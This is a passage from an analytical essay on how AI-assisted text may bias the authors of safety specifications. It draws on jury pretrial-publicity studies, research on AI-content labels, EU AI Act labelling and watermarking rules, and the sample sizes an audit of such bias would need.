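| No use of any AI tool | Closed | Open | Open | Open |
| Only pre-2022 or certified sources | Open | Mostly closed | Open | Open |
| Provenance marks and detectors | Open | Partly closed | Open | Open |
| Venue rules | Open | Partly closed | Open | Open |
| Full seclusion with a vetted library | Closed | Mostly closed | Open within the group | Open |
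| Review by people with different sources | Can correct | Can correct | Can correct | Can correct |

A ban on AI tools would have to cover ordinary web searches or require a search engine without AI summaries, which makes it harder to keep.

A reading list that stops at the end of 2021 contains very little AI text, since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The list could include newer work if each item were certified as human-written, but usually only the writer knows how she wrote it. She could also truthfully certify that she typed every word of a paper whose main argument came from a chatbot.

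Detectors can reduce the amount of AI text but not eliminate it. Suppose 60 of 100 papers had AI help, and a detector catches 70% of those and flags no others. Removing the 42 flagged papers leaves 58, of which 18, or about 31%, are AI-assisted.

Publication venues can filter papers before constraint authors see them. In October 2025 arXiv, the repository where computer scientists post papers before peer review, announced that its computer-science section would take review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had reviewed and accepted them. It was receiving more of them than its moderators could handle, partly because AI had made them easy to write. Constraint authors would use such papers to get an overview of a field. But the rule doesn't restrict AI help in writing them, doesn't cover ordinary research papers, and relies on peer reviewers, some of whom now have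 chatbots do their reviews.

Even full seclusion starts too late to change what the authors already believe. The isolated author in the network model had the advantage of forming her opinion before the community's shift began, yet she still took on 70% of that shift through her colleagues. Review by outsiders is the only measure in the table that can correct existing opinions, and it can do so only afterwards.

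### Jurors who have read the news

Courts have long faced a similar problem. They want jurors to decide on the evidence, but jurors in a well-known case may have read about it for months. According to Kerr's *Effects of Pretrial Publicity on Jurors* (1994), many judges and lawyers think, largely from personal experience, that this rarely matters, but systematic research shows that prejudicial publicity can bias verdicts.

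*Are Lab Studies on PTP Generalizable?* (Daftary-Kapur and Penrod, 2014) describes an unusually realistic test of pretrial publicity, built around the trial of New York police officers charged with manslaughter over the fatal shooting of Sean Bell. Mock jurors took part online in six sessions over ten weeks, receiving new testimony as the real trial unfolded. The 115 jurors in New York had been free to follow the coverage since the shooting, about 14 months before the trial. Another 156 lived in Boston, where only 5% knew of the case. Two weeks before the trial began, the researchers gave the Boston jurors five or ten newspaper articles that favoured one side.

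In Boston, 62.8% of those who had read articles favouring the prosecution found the officers guilty on at least one count, compared with 40% of those who had read articles favouring the defence. The gap in New York was larger, 72.4% against 40.6%, but people there chose their own news and may have picked news that fit their existing views. The Boston figures are therefore better evidence that the articles caused the difference.

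The researchers used New York's standard instructions to tell every participant to avoid coverage of the trial and judge on the evidence alone. The bias lasted through the testimony, closing statements and judge's instructions, and into the final verdict. Every group received the instructions, so the experiment can't show whether they reduced the bias, only that they didn't remove it. A working group shouldn't expect much from telling its members to disregard anything they've read in an AI summary.

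Delay may work better for dry material. Daftary-Kapur and Penrod cite an experiment by Kramer, Kerr and Carroll in which the influence of factual publicity faded with time while that of emotional publicity persisted. A summary of how often grids tolerate a frequency dip is unemotional, so a few months' gap between reading and drafting could help. The New York jurors' 14 months don't show whether such a gap works, because the jurors could keep reading about the case until the trial. For the gap to work, constraint authors would have to stop following their field during those months.

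Not everyone accepts that publicity has a strong effect. *The Jury's Still Out on the Effects of Pretrial Publicity*, from Cal State Fullerton, describes the objections of Jon Bruschke, a communications professor at the university. He points out that real trials usually come six months to two years after the charge, while most experiments leave a gap of days or weeks. People also forget what they read. In another researcher's study, only one participant could recall a drug dealer's name two weeks after reading three front-page stories that mentioned it 17 times. *The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt*, a meta-analysis of 98 findings, reports that the results do depend on the delay and on whether the case is real.

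Bruschke's own study of every federal murder trial over three years found equal conviction rates in cases with heavy publicity and cases with none. He notes that publicity may also bring a defendant better lawyers, which could hide a bias among jurors. Among convicted defendants, more publicity went with longer sentences. This result is the closest to constraint writing, because an experienced professional, the federal judge, normally chooses the number of years. But worse crimes probably attract both more publicity and longer sentences.

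### What happens when the group deliberates

If only some members of a group have read slanted material, the others might correct them or pick up the bias themselves. Ruva and Guenther (2017), in *Keep Your Bias to Yourself*, tested this on 648 students in 126 mock juries. Each student read news stories that were hostile to the defendant, hostile to the victim or about something else. About a week later, the students watched a murder trial and deliberated in groups of four to six.

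In one experiment, roughly half the members of some juries had read hostile stories about the defendant, and the rest had read nothing relevant. These juries judged her much as fully exposed juries did, and their unexposed members had moved towards the exposed ones. In the earlier example, two members of a working group of seven had read AI summaries, and the group's median stayed at 20 years. That calculation assumed the two did not persuade anyone else, and this experiment suggests they might.

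Mixing opposite slants was more successful. Among students who had read stories against the victim, 84% favoured acquittal after deliberating with people who had read the same stories, compared with 64% after deliberating on mixed juries. But the mixed juries did not change how members interpreted the evidence. Deliberation also failed to reduce how often jurors misremembered something from the news stories as part of the trial. An engineer could similarly misremember a figure from a search summary as coming from the operator's report.

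*Your bias is rubbing off on me* (Ruva and Coy, 2020), a later study of 495 students, complicates this. It used a case about a child's death and found that bias spread to unexposed jurors only when the stories other jurors had read favoured the defence. Jurors who had read stories against the defendant became more lenient as they deliberated, and ended up close to those who had read nothing. The researchers think that discussion reminded jurors of the need for proof beyond reasonable doubt. Safety engineers similarly lean towards caution when in doubt, so a group of them might correct a bias towards laxity more readily than a bias towards strictness. That is a guess, since the trial video lasted 21 minutes and the juries had 25 minutes to decide.

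Courts can also sequester a jury, which means keeping its members together, usually in a hotel, and controlling what they see. Welty reports in *Jury Sequestration* that this cost about $360,000 in the Casey Anthony case and nearly $3 million in the O.J. Simpson case, where the jurors revolted against the restrictions. Judges now rarely order it. The experiments above don't show whether sequestration works, because none of them compared sequestered juries with ordinary ones. It also starts with the trial, when the jurors have already read the news.

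Ruva and Coy think the more promising remedies are questioning jurors before selecting them and moving the trial to another town. Moving the trial has no equivalent for constraint authors. A working group could recruit people from other countries or other branches of engineering, who would bring different reading habits, but they would have read AI-assisted text too.

### Labels on AI-written text

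Isolation regimes that allow AI-assisted text but label it depend on readers discounting text they know came from an AI. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested this on 1,601 Americans in 2024. Everyone read an AI-written argument for one of four policies: geoengineering, importing drugs, paying college athletes or making social media platforms liable for content. The researchers told a third of them that an expert AI model had written it, told another third that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

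Support rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, but this is a before-and-after difference with no control group, so it isn't comparable with the smaller effects that Bai and colleagues measured. The comparison between labels is sound, though, and the label made almost no difference. People told that AI had written the message moved 0.11 points more than people who saw no label, and the confidence interval rules out a reduction of more than about two points. The label also didn't change how accurate people thought the message was. People had noticed the label, since 94.6% of those shown the AI label believed it.

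Gallegos and colleagues picked policies that people rarely discuss and that don't divide the parties, so that participants would be open to persuasion. This makes the result more relevant to safety specifications, where few people hold firm views on the exact question. Prior knowledge of the policy did not change the effect of the label. But the label described the AI model as an "expert", and the researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages by hand. A warning that an unchecked chatbot wrote something might have a larger effect.

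Labels have worked in other experiments. *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labeling AI-generated images lowered belief in the claims they implied, by between a fifth and a quarter of a standard deviation. An image persuades partly because people take it for a photograph of something that happened, and a label removes that reason to believe it. Learning who wrote an argument about reserve capacity doesn't change how good the argument is. But *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, cites research by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made health messages less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset the effect.

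Even if a label worked perfectly, readers couldn't tell from it whether the text was slanted, so they would discount an accurate AI-written account of battery failures as much as a misleading one.

### What European law now requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required anyone who professionally publishes AI-generated text on a matter of public interest to label it visibly (Hamit, 2026, *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*). These matters include science, security and the environment. Since the same date, developers have also had to build a hidden, machine-readable mark into most of the text their systems produce. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

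The duty to add the hidden mark now also covers systems that were on the market before August, which had until 2 December to comply, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026). The extension came from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50* reports. Publishers don't have to label what they produced before August.

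The visible label requirement has a large exemption for text that has had substantive human review and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. Checking the spelling and grammar is not enough, but a researcher who drafts a paper with a chatbot and revises it carefully can publish it unlabelled, as can a consultancy that edits an AI-written report. The exemption is sensible if the purpose is to stop publishers passing off raw machine output, but constraint authors are most likely to read and trust this kind of text, reviewed and published under a human name.

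The hidden mark has no such exemption, but people can't see it. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) describes Anthropic's plan to put a statistical watermark in future Claude models' choice of words. Software can use the watermark to estimate how likely it is that Claude helped write a passage. The Union's voluntary code on marking sets a threshold of 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, because watermarking very short texts would spoil them. The one-sentence answer about serious dips every twenty years would fall well below that. The engineer in that example also put the figure in her paper in her own words, so any watermark would have been lost.

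Watermarks could still be useful for measurement. A working group could scan everything on its reading list to estimate how much of it came from models that watermark their output, without relying on telltale words like "delves". But the group could not tell from the scan whether a model had supplied the argument or only tidied the punctuation.

### What authors lose

A reading list that ends in 2021 would exclude *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* itself, along with every study of the AI systems the rules are supposed to govern. A list of recent papers written without AI help would be short in some fields. If the estimate by Holzwarth and colleagues is right, it would have left out about eight of every nine biomedical papers published in December 2025. The excluded papers would include findings about hazards. For example, an author who never reads that a battery fails more often in the cold will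 write a rule that is too loose for winter.

Whether isolation makes an estimate more accurate depends on how much evidence it removes. Suppose there are 40 test reports on how often a battery fails in the cold, and each is off by about 10 percentage points in a random direction. Ten reports had no AI help. The other 30 also share a lean of b points. The expected squared error is the squared lean of the average plus its random part:

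all 40 reports: (0.75b)² + 10²/40 = (0.75b)² + 2.5

the 10 unassisted reports: 10²/10 = 10

The ten unassisted reports give the better estimate only if the lean, b, is more than about 3.7 points, so that (0.75b)² is more than 7.5. With ten times as many reports in the same proportions, a lean of 1.2 points would be enough. Isolation therefore harms accuracy most where evidence is scarce, as it is for AI systems that nobody has run for long.

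This suggests treating the two halves of a specification differently. For the factual half, such as failure rates, authors could read everything and check it. For the other half, such as how many blackouts people should tolerate, they lose less by setting AI-assisted commentary aside. They would still miss some good arguments, and what they had already read could still influence them.

Seclusion would also change who writes the rules. Jurors tend to drop out of sequestered trials because of personal hardship, and an engineer who runs a control room can hardly leave work for the months it takes to write a grid policy. The remaining authors would be people with few operational duties, who know less about how the grid behaves. A complete ban on AI tools would rule out the plans in which AI systems help draft specifications and look for gaps in them.

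### Reducing the harm instead

A working group can instead accept that AI-assisted text will reach it and try to limit the damage. Using several models is the easiest step but probably the weakest, because the model families that Tsirtsis and colleagues audited had similar leans. If three models turn an opinion of 0.4 into 0.43, 0.44 and 0.45, the average is 0.04 too high, even though their agreement looks reassuring.

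Having one model argue both sides may be more useful. When Tsirtsis and colleagues put an ideological viewpoint in the models' instructions, the leans moved in the expected direction. For example, the lean in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed as the viewpoint became more conservative. An author could ask the model to summarise the evidence once as an engineer who thinks the present limit is too loose, and again as one who thinks it is too strict. Anything that appears in only one summary deserves a closer look. The mixed juries give some reason to hope that opposite slants partly cancel, at least if they are about equally strong. But if the model leaves out a consideration whichever viewpoint it is given, both summaries will lack it.

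Tracing each number to primary evidence would have caught the mistake in the grid example, because the operators' own documents would have shown how much they disagreed. A clause contains few numbers, so this is manageable. Tracing helps much less with a hazard the draft never mentions, since there is no claim to trace. To find such hazards, the group would have to start from incident records and ask which incidents the draft would have prevented.

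Each author could also privately write down the limit she favours, her reasons and where she got them, before drafting begins and again at the end. A move from one dip in 30 years to one in 20 is fine if she can point to new test data, but worth discussing with the group if she can't say what changed her mind. Noting sources as she reads would guard against the memory errors that Ruva and Guenther found. But anything she absorbed before the first day would be recorded as her own opinion, and writing a view down may make her more reluctant to change it, even when she has good reason to.

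Scheduled revision lets the authors use later evidence to correct a bad rule, provided they don't simply start from the current one. In the earlier example, starting from the current rule loosened the limit at every revision. If the authors went back each time to their own recorded figure of one breach in 30 years and gave the AI summaries the same weight as before, they would get one in 20 however often they revised. The original influence would remain but would not build up. To remove it, they would need evidence from outside the loop, such as how many breaches the grid had and how those breaches harmed the people affected.

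### Why an audit is hard

An audit would compare constraint authors who had read AI-assisted text with others who had not. Suppose it places each author's view of tolerable risk on a scale from 0 to 1, where opinions have a standard deviation of 0.25, and looks for a shift of 0.05, or 0.2 standard deviations. At the usual 5% significance level, the earlier formula for an 80% chance of detection gives the number of authors needed in each group:

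n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 390

That makes about 780 authors in total for a single specification question. Comparing two groups of seven could reliably detect only a shift of about 0.37 or more, enough to move someone from the middle of the scale most of the way to one end.

Measuring the same people before and after exposure reduces the number of people a study needs, because an author's earlier answer explains much of how her later answer differs from other people's. Gallegos and colleagues did this, and calculated from a pilot study that they needed 500 people for each label to detect a difference of 3 points out of 100. The number needed falls with the square of the difference, so by the same standard a difference of 5 points would take about 180 people per group. But the first measurement has to come before the exposure, and most authors have already been exposed.

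The lack of an unexposed group is a bigger obstacle than the number of authors. The auditors could use people who avoid AI-assisted text for comparison, but if those people resemble the isolated author in the network model, they have taken on 70% of the shift from their colleagues. The two groups would then differ by 0.015 instead of 0.05, and the audit would need about 4,400 authors in each.

A small group could be tested more intensively. Each of seven authors could judge 112 short questions about tolerable risk, half chosen at random to follow an AI summary and the rest to follow the underlying sources. That gives 392 judgements in each condition. Because one person's answers tend to be similar, these would give less precise results than answers from 392 different people, although comparing each author's answers between conditions would recover some of the lost precision. The test would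 show how much reading a new summary shifts these authors' judgements. It could not detect a shift that happened before they joined the group, because that shift would affect both sets of answers.
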